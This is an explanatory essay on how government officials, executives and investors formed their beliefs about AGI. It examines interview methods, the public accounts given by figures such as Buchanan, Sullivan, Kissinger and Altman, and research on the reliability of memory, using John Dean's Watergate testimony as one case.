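# Interviewing officials, executives and investors about where their views of AGI came from

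## What does it mean to ask where an official's view of AGI came from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some heads of government, national-security officials, executives and investors now treat it as decisive for the power of states and firms. Each of them came to that view by hearing it from somebody, reading something, or watching a machine do a job they had thought only people could do. Political scientists, historians and psychologists have methods for reconstructing how a person came to a belief. Most of these methods involve asking the person and then checking the answer.

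### AGI and the strategic view

People use the term AGI for different things. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that tests advanced AI models, collects some of them. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, writing about nanotechnology and international security, described systems that rival the human brain and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of five levels in 2023 and put ChatGPT on the lowest. Other definitions set economic thresholds, such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10 percent. A minister who remembers taking AGI seriously in 2023 could have any of these in mind, and on DeepMind's scale a weak form already existed by then.

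The meaning of AGI can also change within one conversation. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, traces the term through *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Ezra Klein's podcast interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. AGI first means "doing basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", but better. After several revisions, it comes to mean "systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs". Salvaggio objects that this last definition would include a calculator.

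The strategic view of AGI is the further belief that whoever first builds or controls AGI gains a decisive advantage, or at least that AGI is a top concern of state or corporate strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the strong version in a popular essay, writing that AGI would bring a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the essay critically.

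One can expect AGI soon without believing that. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national-security practitioners, most of them current or former US officials, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Their median guess for when AI would reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. Yet, given the choice, the respondents would not have prioritized general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. One suggested that the decisive contest might be over which models third countries adopt, rather than who leads at the frontier. An interviewer who wants to know where an official's strategy came from, but asks only about "AGI", may therefore learn where the official's forecast came from instead.

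### Why it matters who persuaded whom

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent scientists and executives signed it. Less than two weeks later, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI. That November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine states, including China, endorsed its declaration, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). These events look like a success for the people who gave the warnings.

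The warnings may also have backfired. A government that learns that AGI could end the world also learns that AGI would be very powerful, and it may decide to build it first. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that AI's boosters and those who warn of extinction both reinforce the same picture of a technology with supreme capabilities. By early 2025 the summit series had become an "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, lists several possible causes of the shift, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition. We would expect a stronger sense of competition if the warnings had backfired, but better Chinese models could also have produced it.

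Knowing who persuaded whom would settle part of this dispute. The claim that warnings backfired is stronger if the officials who now favour a race first took AGI seriously because of people who warned against one, and weaker if they took the idea from companies or from watching a rival state. Salvaggio thinks the companies persuaded them, since investment in those companies depends on the promise of AGI. Some of the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed had a similar worry, and one wrote that ignorance makes policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims". But these are opinions about how other people formed their beliefs, and those people might give a different account.

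The answer also bears on where money goes. An advocate here means a person or group outside government that tries to persuade decision-makers of a view about AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by an advocate, urges people in AI governance to judge their work by "minds moved". It also reports that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. Meetings are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

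### Four claims in one sentence

Take an invented official, Anna Reyes, the deputy national security adviser of a middling power. A newspaper reports that she got her view of AGI from the chief executive of an AI company, with whom she had dinner in March 2023. The report runs together four claims:

- **Exposure:** she met the idea.
- **Adoption:** she came to believe it.
- **Source:** the executive persuaded her.
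- **Effect:** her belief changed a decision.

An official can be exposed to a view without adopting it. Over dinner the executive argues that the first country with AGI will dominate the others. Reyes can repeat the argument to her colleagues the next morning, but she thinks it is a sales pitch. Diaries, visitor logs and speeches often prove only exposure. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions a speech to the European Parliament that echoed the extinction warning. The speaker, or whoever drafted the speech, had come across the warning, but the echo doesn't show that she believed it.

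Now suppose Reyes does come to believe the argument in late 2024, after reading an intelligence assessment of a rival's data centres. The newspaper is right that she first heard the idea at dinner and that she believes it now, but the executive did not persuade her.

Or suppose the executive did persuade her, but her new view didn't affect what she did. In 2025 she signs an order restricting chip exports. Her ministry had drafted it two years earlier with ordinary weapons in mind, the prime minister had already made the decision, and anyone in her post would have signed.

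Even if the executive did persuade Reyes, that doesn't show how much difference the dinner made. A source's counterfactual influence is the difference between what a person believes and what they would have believed without that source. If a briefing paper with the same argument was due on her desk in April and would have convinced her, the dinner changed her mind only a month sooner.

In practice, an argument can change what an office does even if the official who heads it never adopts the argument. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, describe a man who works to influence US legislators and had persuaded a senior congressional aide that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention. He helped the aide change a small piece of wording in a directive, which steered a significant amount of money to ethics research. He said the member of Congress neither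 cared about the issue nor understood it.

People can also hold a conclusion without having met the usual argument for it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts what they had heard of and, separately, what they agreed with. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This is the idea that advanced systems with different final goals will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Many of the experts who agreed must have reached their view some other way.

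### Belief and justification

Reyes might also have used the AGI argument to win a budget fight without believing it. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, separates ideas that influence a choice from talk that justifies the choice afterwards. On this account, explaining a decision by an idea means claiming that the decision-makers sincerely held the idea and that it shaped how they saw and reasoned about their options. Their public statements are evidence for that claim, but politicians often have reason to take positions they do not believe.

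Jacobs proposes tests for telling belief from justification, and uses the Soviet Union of the 1980s to show why the two are hard to separate. Mikhail Gorbachev and his allies may have taken a softer line towards the West because they had changed their minds about security. But a Western arms build-up and a weak economy at home also gave them reason to reduce hostility, whatever they believed. Even if new beliefs drove the policy, these pressures had probably helped the people who held them gain power, and if the pressures themselves drove it, Soviet leaders had every reason to talk as though their beliefs had changed.

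Something similar probably happens in AI companies. A board that wants to raise billions for AGI will tend to choose a chief executive who believes in AGI, and that belief will be both sincere and good for business. Showing that someone benefits from a belief therefore does little to show that they don't hold it.

### Ways of asking

An elite interview is a research interview with someone chosen for their position in, or direct knowledge of, the decisions under study. Evans, in *Elite Interviewing*, a guide for politics students, advises starting with documents and statistics wherever they can answer the question, because an interview gives one person's perceptions, which poor information or bias may have distorted. Interviews are most useful where the written record is thin. How someone came to a private conviction is therefore a plausible subject for an interview, since few officials write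 such things down at the time. Evans thinks most political scientists use a semi-structured form, with a set list of questions and room to follow up.

An oral history is a recorded, usually archived, interview about a person's past, made for later users as well as the interviewer. The University of Virginia's Miller Center interviewed nearly 80 officials and staff of the Obama administration, for between several hours and a whole day each, and released the cleared transcripts in March 2026 (Miller Center, *About the Barack Obama Oral History Project*). Columbia University has a separate archive of more than 450 interviews (Columbia Magazine, *Obama Presidency Oral History Archive is Now Available*, 2026). Many of the Miller Center's interviews cover a person's whole life and career, which is useful here because an official's view of AGI may go back to a book or a friendship from long before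 they took office.

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the traces that each step should have left. Jacobs calls these "observable footprints" and would look for them in sequences of events, flows of information and the membership of organisations, as well as in what leaders said. If the dinner converted Reyes, the argument should be absent from her memos before March 2023 and appear in some later ones. Such memos are contemporaneous documents, meaning records made at the time. Anything she later tells anyone about what happened or why is testimony. Testimony is open to recall bias (systematic error in what people remember) and self-serving attribution (explaining events in a way that credits oneself or one's side). Researchers guard against both by triangulation, which means checking one source against others that are likely to have different errors.

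Journalists, podcast hosts and lawyers also collect testimony, but for different purposes. A reporter needs a story, usually soon, and has little use for officials who cannot remember where their views came from. A scholar needs to include those officials in the sample, must ask everyone comparable questions, and should publish the method so that others can criticise it.

Podcast hosts often get more time with powerful people than scholars do. Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* comes from a series that began as "exit interviews" with civil servants newly free to talk. Dwarkesh Patel published his conversations with Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella, Demis Hassabis and others as an oral history. Foundation for American Innovation's *Between Hype and History*, a review of the book, notes that Patel cares most about his guests' ideas and what they mean for the future, which leaves less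 room for how the guests formed those ideas. People may also try to persuade the host. Klein opens his interview with Buchanan by saying that people from AI labs and former White House officials had been calling him for months about AGI.

A lawyer questions a witness under oath, often with the witness's own emails in hand, and a witness who lies can face a penalty. Few scholars have this leverage. But the lawyer is trying to win, asks only about what bears on the case, and faces a witness whom other lawyers have prepared.

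### What researchers have asked so far

The people who build and study AI have answered many questions about their views. In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presenting standard arguments that AI could be an existential risk and asking for their reactions. Field drew the statements for his survey from 42 of those interviews. He also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and measured agreement before and after. This shows a source's effect on someone's views about as directly as anyone can observe it, though only over a few minutes.

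For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe and what mistakes their field had made. He asked them to reason from their own picture of the world rather than defer to other people's opinions. That was sensible for his purpose, but it discouraged remarks that would show who had influenced them.

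Research on officials mostly records what they think. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations and received 111 sets of answers, 16 of them by interview, to more than 70 questions. None of their 58 findings concerns where the beliefs came from, and because they recruited through professional networks, their sample probably leans towards people who already thought AI important. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares survey waves from 2022 and 2023. It shows that local officials grew more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, but not who or what made them so. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to collect and score the public statements of every member of Congress, which is evidence of what members say. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* gives the persuader's side, in one advocate's account of 60 to 80 meetings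 on Capitol Hill.

Searches in early December 2026 found no systematic published study that asked officials how they came to their views of AGI. The closest is by Nathan and Hyams, who interviewed 16 people in late 2019 and 2020, including civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of AI and biotechnology over the next 50 to 100 years and how well institutions were handling them, but some interviewees also talked about influence. One had read theoretical work on the dangers of AGI and then raised them with decision-makers. Another, with experience at the United Nations, thought that a small change in how a bright young person framed the world might one day redirect tens of billions of dollars. The interviewee said that the conversation behind such a change could be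 the most influential thing they ever did, but that they would never know.

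## What have officials, executives and investors said so far?

Without a systematic study, the evidence is what individuals have said on podcasts, to reporters and in their own essays. Most of them are American. Several had left office by the time they spoke, and a few had begun working for or advising AI companies.

### Buchanan and the scaling laws

Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, has probably given the fullest account. In March 2025, about six weeks after leaving office, he told Ezra Klein that he had seen clear "trend lines" in AI while at the White House. He saw no inconsistency in plotting those lines and concluding that a transformative technology would arrive soon, while not yet having a plan for 2027 or 2028. His account explains why he finds the view reasonable, but not when he first held it or who showed him the trends.

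Ben Buchanan said when his views formed in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. By then he was at SAIS, the Johns Hopkins school of international affairs, and did some advising for Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. He said he had started exploring AI in 2014 or 2015 because it intrigued him, and that he did not know then where it was heading. He became convinced "somewhere in the 2018-2020 period" that AI would matter for international affairs and that computing power, or "compute", mattered most in AI.

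Buchanan said that two technical results together gave him and others heading into the Biden administration conviction about compute. The first was the scaling-laws paper of January 2020, by researchers including several future founders of Anthropic. They trained language models of many sizes and found that their error in predicting text fell smoothly as compute, data and model size increased. When data and model size grew in step, each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by roughly 11 percent. Anyone could extend the trend to estimate how much a bigger budget would reduce the error. The second result was GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020.

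Buchanan's writing from 2020 supports his account of what he believed and when, and shows that he was interested in compute before ChatGPT made it fashionable. In Foreign Affairs that summer, he complained that policymakers cared about data and algorithms but treated compute, a point of leverage between nations, as "a boring commodity". His "AI triad" paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, presented the same three ingredients as a framework for national-security decisions (CSET, 2020).

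The article is weaker evidence about what convinced him. It opens with a general argument for caring about compute: learning algorithms perform trillions of calculations and stall without fast processors. Someone who had never heard of the scaling laws could have written that. The order of events is also a little unclear. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many of his colleagues had written about the theory behind the chip policy in 2019 as well as 2020, and that the scaling-laws paper "put real math behind the intuition that a few people had". If he was one of those few, the paper strengthened a belief he already held.

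Andrej Karpathy, who had no part in chip policy, remembers GPT-3 in much the same way. He was a founding member of OpenAI and was running AI at Tesla when GPT-3 came out in 2020. In May 2024, he recalled that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times larger, because the field lacked ideas. The GPT-3 paper showed him that simply training a bigger model would improve its performance on many practical tasks. His account makes Buchanan's more plausible, since it shows that the same result could change an informed reader's mind.

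Someone can believe that compute matters without believing that AGI is near. Buchanan and his colleagues worked in 2021 and 2022 on export controls to keep advanced chips from China, and he told ChinaTalk that those controls made sense without any assumption about AGI. The team had justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and cryptology. But *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that concern about AGI partly drove the controls, along with a belief that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance. Both accounts could be right if the team believed more than it said in public. The timing may also explain some of the difference, since the article says that concern about AGI grew among senior officials after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls.

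### Sullivan and his staff

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has talked about his views on AI in at least three interviews since leaving office. In the summer of 2025, as a Harvard professor, he appeared on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked what had most informed his thinking, and offered private talks with company chiefs, hands-on use and "manifesto type documents" as possible answers. Sullivan replied that he had consulted widely, meeting the heads of all the frontier AI labs, technologists sceptical of AI, investors and academics.

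That answer describes good practice for a national security adviser, but Sullivan didn't say which of these people had changed his mind. He was more specific when Labenz asked about the alarming demonstrations that AI safety advocates give to members of Congress. Sullivan said demos early in his time in office "definitely made an impression", because seeing a capability live affects people differently from hearing it described. He didn't say who had given them. One more question could have established whether they came from companies, advocates or the government's own staff.

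Hands-on use was probably a minor influence on Sullivan while he was in government. He called himself an avid user of AI tools by 2025 but said he had used them much less in office. He had also read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one company's AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, and had called people to ask how right it was. It came out in April 2025, three months after he left the White House, so it can't have influenced what he did there.

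Labenz also asked Sullivan how "AGI-pilled" he was. Sullivan said he took seriously that transformative AI could arrive within a couple of years, but did not think it certain even by 2030. He had a hard time with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI might repeatedly build better AI, and preferred to list concrete risks and opportunities. His strategic view doesn't depend on a confident forecast. If advocates or company chiefs gave him the standard argument for an intelligence explosion, he seems to have accepted only part of it.

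In a second 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan described staff who had "no trouble banging on my door" to remind him of long-term work such as chip controls while he was dealing with Ukraine and the Middle East. Buchanan, describing the same relationship from the staff's side, named Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins as colleagues who arrived in 2021 with convictions about compute, and said Sullivan "heard us out" when few people cared about AI.

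Sullivan and Buchanan agree, which is some evidence that junior staff brought the idea to their chief. But they were allies in the same policy fight, and Buchanan spoke later, to the same host, who brought up Sullivan's interview. A memo from 2021, or the recollection of an official who had opposed the controls, would be better evidence than a third friendly interview.

Sullivan later said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* that in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, "we had conviction" that AI would change almost everything and that leading in it depended on compute. He was explaining a speech from that September in which he called for "as large a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies. The speech and the controls that followed in October show that his team acted before the public excitement began, but not how much expectations about AI motivated those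 actions, since, as Buchanan says, one could support the controls for other reasons.

Transformer looks for the source outside government, pointing to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who chaired a national commission on AI, and to CSET and the RAND Corporation. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded both think tanks. Citing reporting by *WIRED*, Transformer traces key work on the controls to people whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Buchanan and Chhabra. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so the article is hardly written to flatter its backers. Still, shared employers and grants mostly show that officials had the chance to encounter an idea. In their own accounts, Buchanan and Sullivan credit technical results, meetings and colleagues. Whether they leave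 out advocates who mattered is a question for later.

### What two senators heard

Members of Congress sometimes explain their views on the same day they hear the evidence. On 17 September 2024, a Senate subcommittee heard from former insiders at AI companies, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher. They testified that the companies were seriously trying to build AGI. According to TIME, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, then said that the idea of AI as smart as people was "very far from science fiction" and that the latest prediction was one to three years.

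Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said he trusted the witnesses because they had seen the technology first-hand and had less of a vested interest than executives in painting a rosy picture. Politicians rarely explain so clearly why they believe one source over another, and Hawley did so before his memory could fade. However, a subcommittee's chair has a large say in what it hears about, so Blumenthal probably took AGI seriously before the hearing began. Both senators were also speaking in public, where praising whistleblowers carries little risk.

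### The Trump administration before and after Mythos

Dean Ball drafted most of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, while at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He left soon afterwards and gave Statecraft an 85-minute exit interview. He explained how he got agencies to approve the text and why he visited them in person. The host didn't ask where his view of AGI came from, and he didn't say.

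Most of the research behind the plan came before Ball joined the government, and he had concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas. "You have to come in with ideas fully baked," he said. An interviewer who asked only about his months in office would miss the more important period before them. When the host asked about the 10,000 public comments on the plan, Ball readily recalled learning about electricity for data centres from some of them, so he may well have been able to answer a direct question about AGI too.

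Ball has since said that he thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years (Wiblin, 2025, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*). He also offered a theory about how other people form their views. He told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that some critics of AI on the progressive left could never become "AGI-pilled", because they would have to believe that big technology companies were about to do something meaningful.

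In June 2026, Dean Ball announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026) that he was going to work on frontier AI policy for OpenAI. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that the Action Plan, which he had drafted, was a "hermeneutics exercise", written for the Washington of 2025 but also for future readers who would think more about AGI. A researcher who searched the plan for Ball's opinion of AGI would therefore probably underestimate how seriously he took it. But Ball gave this account a year later, when he was about to join a company that is trying to build AGI.

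Other administration officials had dismissed talk of AI's dangers. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had effectively proven it wrong. By May 2026, the White House was considering a formal government review of new AI models.

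Journalists mostly attribute the Trump administration's shift on AI to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited access to it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* puts it as "What changed? Mythos". The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. His account of the planned review relies on a *New York Times* report, which cited unnamed US officials. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* gives a similar explanation and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos. Its sources on the talks between government and industry are unnamed, and many work at AI companies. The one White House official it quotes, also unnamed, called discussion of possible executive orders "speculation".

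A month later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had been "receptive" to the concerns of her colleague Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Wiles then helped to reopen contact with Anthropic, according to the article, which names no source for this account. Neither Axios article nor Platformer's column quotes a named official saying that Mythos changed their mind.

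Given the timing, Mythos probably contributed to the government's change of position. Officials began to plan reviews soon after a demonstration of a new ability, and agencies that the administration had told to stop using Anthropic's products were now trying to get access to the model. But some of the change may have come from a shift in who had influence, rather than from anyone changing their mind. Sacks had left his post as AI czar before the May reports, and Krishnan was about to leave. Public anger about data centres was also growing.

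These accounts also concern a narrower belief than the strategic view of AGI. An official can decide that a model is a dangerous hacking tool and still think, as Krishnan does, that AGI is far away. Axios reported in May that the White House still saw beating China in AI as an existential priority. Signed statements from people near the administration go further. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) writes that releases of AI models "are now national security events" and warns against looking only at their cyber capabilities. Mahmood published this through the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and does not speak for the government.

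### A talk, a memo and a film

Before ChatGPT was released, some powerful people had already described how they discovered AI. Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state in the 1970s, did so in the June 2018 issue of *The Atlantic*. He wrote that three years earlier he had nearly skipped a session on AI at a transatlantic conference, but stayed because the speaker began to describe a program that would soon challenge the world's best Go players. The program, DeepMind's AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

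Kissinger's story holds up fairly well. He did not name the conference, but the Bilderberg Meeting of June 2015, a private gathering of European and North American leaders, fits his description. The organisers' published agenda included artificial intelligence, and their participant list included both Kissinger and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Kissinger had no AI company to promote, and the story is not very flattering to him, since he presents himself as an ignorant latecomer. The talk left him worried about machines that reach conclusions people can't explain. He does not argue in his essay that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others.

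In August 2018, *The New York Times* reported that Jim Mattis, the secretary of defense, had quoted Kissinger's essay in a May memo urging President Trump to create a national AI strategy. A memo is better evidence than a recollection, and this one shows that Mattis knew the essay and thought it would help to persuade Trump. It doesn't show that Kissinger persuaded Mattis. Mattis had already told reporters in February, three months before the essay came out, that AI was making him question his old belief that the nature of war never changes.

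The film story comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff. In October 2023, as Biden signed an executive order on AI, Reed told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David. Reed said that if the president had not been worried about AI before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Some retellings claimed that Tom Cruise had inspired the order. Biden had already dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, before the film opened in July. Reed was there for the film, so his account is good evidence that Biden saw it. The only evidence that it affected Biden's beliefs is Reed's impression, which he offered partly as a joke.

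Also in May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met three AI chief executives. The meeting has enough documentation to cover separately.

### Founders and investors

Executives and investors are freer than officials to say who influenced them. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Yudkowsky is a writer who has argued for two decades that AGI could kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

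This is unusually direct credit to an advocate, from someone with first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding. Altman was also teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted to prevent dangerous AGI, by telling him he had hastened it. "Many of us" may or may not include Altman himself. In a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he called *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the best thing he had seen on the subject. Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's work, so Yudkowsky may have influenced Altman partly through the book.

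The claim about DeepMind has some support. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, has often said that Yudkowsky's essays drew him into the subject in 2009 and that he then arranged to meet Yudkowsky. He told the story to *The Guardian* in 2019. Tallinn has since donated large sums for work on AI risk, so he too has a reason to stress the warnings, but he told much the same story long before ChatGPT came out.

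Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. People often cite the post as the origin of his concern. But in June, before the book came out, Musk had told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology. The book may have sharpened his view or given him better arguments for it. (His later testimony in court about founding OpenAI raises other problems.)

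Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, traces his interest back the furthest. He has said many times that as a student in California in the 1970s he saw a magazine photograph of a microchip and wept. In June 2024 he told shareholders that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence, by which he means AI 10,000 times smarter than people. No document could confirm that he wept, and being moved by a photograph of a chip is not the same as having a view about AGI. There is better evidence that his enthusiasm predates ChatGPT. At a conference in Barcelona in February 2017, he predicted that a single chip would reach an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. SoftBank had bought the chip designer Arm the year before, so by then he also had a large financial stake in the idea.

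Company chiefs sometimes fail to pass on their convictions. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". Like Reyes in the invented example, this official heard the strategic view of AGI from a chief executive and did not adopt it.

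### A sample that selected itself

The people in this collection chose to talk, and hosts invited them because they had interesting things to say about AI. Officials who never thought much about AGI don't give such interviews, nor do those who can't remember how they came to their view. Podcast hosts seldom ask sceptics such as Krishnan who persuaded them that AGI is far off. Serving officials have mostly spoken anonymously, through reporters. None of the accounts here comes from a Chinese official. We would therefore learn little about how often each kind of source persuades officials in general by counting how often these people name it.

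The table lists the sources that people, or others speaking about them, have named for their views of AGI, along with the relevant evidence from the time for each.

| Kind of source | Who names it | Evidence from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Technical results | Buchanan (scaling laws, GPT-3); Karpathy (GPT-3) | Buchanan's 2020 article shows his belief in compute, but not what caused it |
| Demonstrations and new models | Sullivan (early demos); journalists, for Trump officials (Mythos) | Policy moved soon after Mythos; Sacks had also left his post |
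| Company chiefs | Sullivan, among many people he met | One official dismissed Altman's 2017 pitch |
| Company insiders | Blumenthal and Hawley | The senators spoke at the hearing itself |
| Colleagues | Sullivan (his staff); Axios, for Wiles (Bessent) | Buchanan agrees with Sullivan, but is not an independent witness |
| Talks | Kissinger (AlphaGo) | The 2015 Bilderberg agenda and list of participants fit |
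| Books, essays and scenarios | Musk (Bostrom); Mattis (Kissinger); Sullivan (*AI 2027*) | Musk and Mattis had voiced concern earlier; Sullivan had left office |
| Films | Reed, for Biden (*Mission: Impossible*) | Biden had joined a meeting with AI company chiefs two months before the film opened |
| Advocates | Altman and Tallinn (Yudkowsky) | Altman's 2015 blog post recommended Bostrom |
| Early personal experience | Son (photograph of a microchip) | His 2017 forecast predates ChatGPT, but nothing confirms the photograph's effect |

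## How well can people remember where a belief came from?

Most of the accounts so far come from people looking back over several years. Jake Sullivan spoke after he left office about what his team believed in 2022, and Masayoshi Son described a photograph he saw in the 1970s. Even people who try to be accurate can misremember such things. Psychologists have studied these errors by comparing people's memories with records made at the time. One of the most detailed comparisons concerns a White House official.

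### John Dean and the White House tapes

John Dean, counsel to President Richard Nixon, helped to hide the White House's involvement in the June 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. A year later he testified against Nixon before a Senate committee. His 245-page statement described dozens of meetings. He had no diary, so he had gone through newspaper cuttings and tried to recall what he was doing when each story appeared. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then discovered that Nixon had been secretly recording conversations in the Oval Office.

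Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings. On 15 September 1972 a grand jury indicted only the Watergate burglars and two minor figures, and Nixon called Dean in. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job and was pleased that the case had stopped where it did. Dean also remembered warning that the cover-up might one day unravel. In the transcript, Nixon says none of this at the start of the meeting, and Dean gives no warning but predicts that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did praise Dean later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot that striking phrase. Neisser thinks Dean was describing the meeting as he felt it should have gone.

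Dean also confused who had said what. He testified that Nixon told him J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, had revealed that Nixon's 1968 campaign was bugged. Nixon did bring up the bugging, but Dean was the one who mentioned Hoover. An interviewer who asks an official "who first raised AGI, you or him?" is asking for this kind of detail.

Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 better. He had asked for it to warn Nixon how serious things had become, and he spent most of the first hour delivering a prepared report. His testimony captured the gist of that hour, including his remark about a "cancer" close to the presidency, which he had planned the day before. But he wrongly told the senators he had warned that the cancer would kill the president.

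Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, joined them after an hour, and Dean forgot almost all of the conversation that followed. He did remember Nixon saying he could get a million dollars to pay the burglars, who were blackmailing the White House. Nixon said this several times that day, though Dean placed it on 13 March. He told the committee that he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman to say it, but the transcript for 13 March contains no such remark.

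Hard questioning didn't help much. When Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words about the indictments, Dean first admitted that he was partly inferring them. Baker kept pressing, and Dean eventually claimed that a compliment he had imagined was close to the exact language. Neisser suspects that the exchange made Dean more willing to vouch for particular words and made him look more credible.

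Yet Dean was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up, wanted it to succeed and was willing to pay for it, which was what mattered most. Neisser's explanation is that Dean's memories were "repisodic", meaning that what felt to him like the memory of one conversation stood for a series of similar ones. Nixon had shown the same attitude in meeting after meeting, so Dean could get a single meeting wrong and still describe that attitude correctly.

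Neisser's study covers only one man and two conversations, and Neisser guessed that Dean's ambition made him reconstruct more than most people would. But an official who says one dinner convinced her about AGI may well be combining a year of dinners, briefings and demonstrations into the evening that best represents them.

Dean also had an easier task than she does. He was remembering what other people had said about a scheme he never doubted existed, whereas she has to remember her own earlier opinion, which she may have since given up.

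### Forgetting that one ever thought otherwise

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) call a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman "truly stunning". High school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children between districts to integrate schools by race. One to two weeks later, the researchers formed groups of three students who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently against the group's view. Students who had opposed busing became less opposed, and most of those who had supported it came to oppose it.

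The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check the recalled answers for accuracy. Students in a control group, who had not taken part in the discussion, remembered theirs accurately. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. None of the students said the discussion had changed their mind. They behaved as though their new view was "the position they had basically always held", and many said the discussion had given them more support for it.

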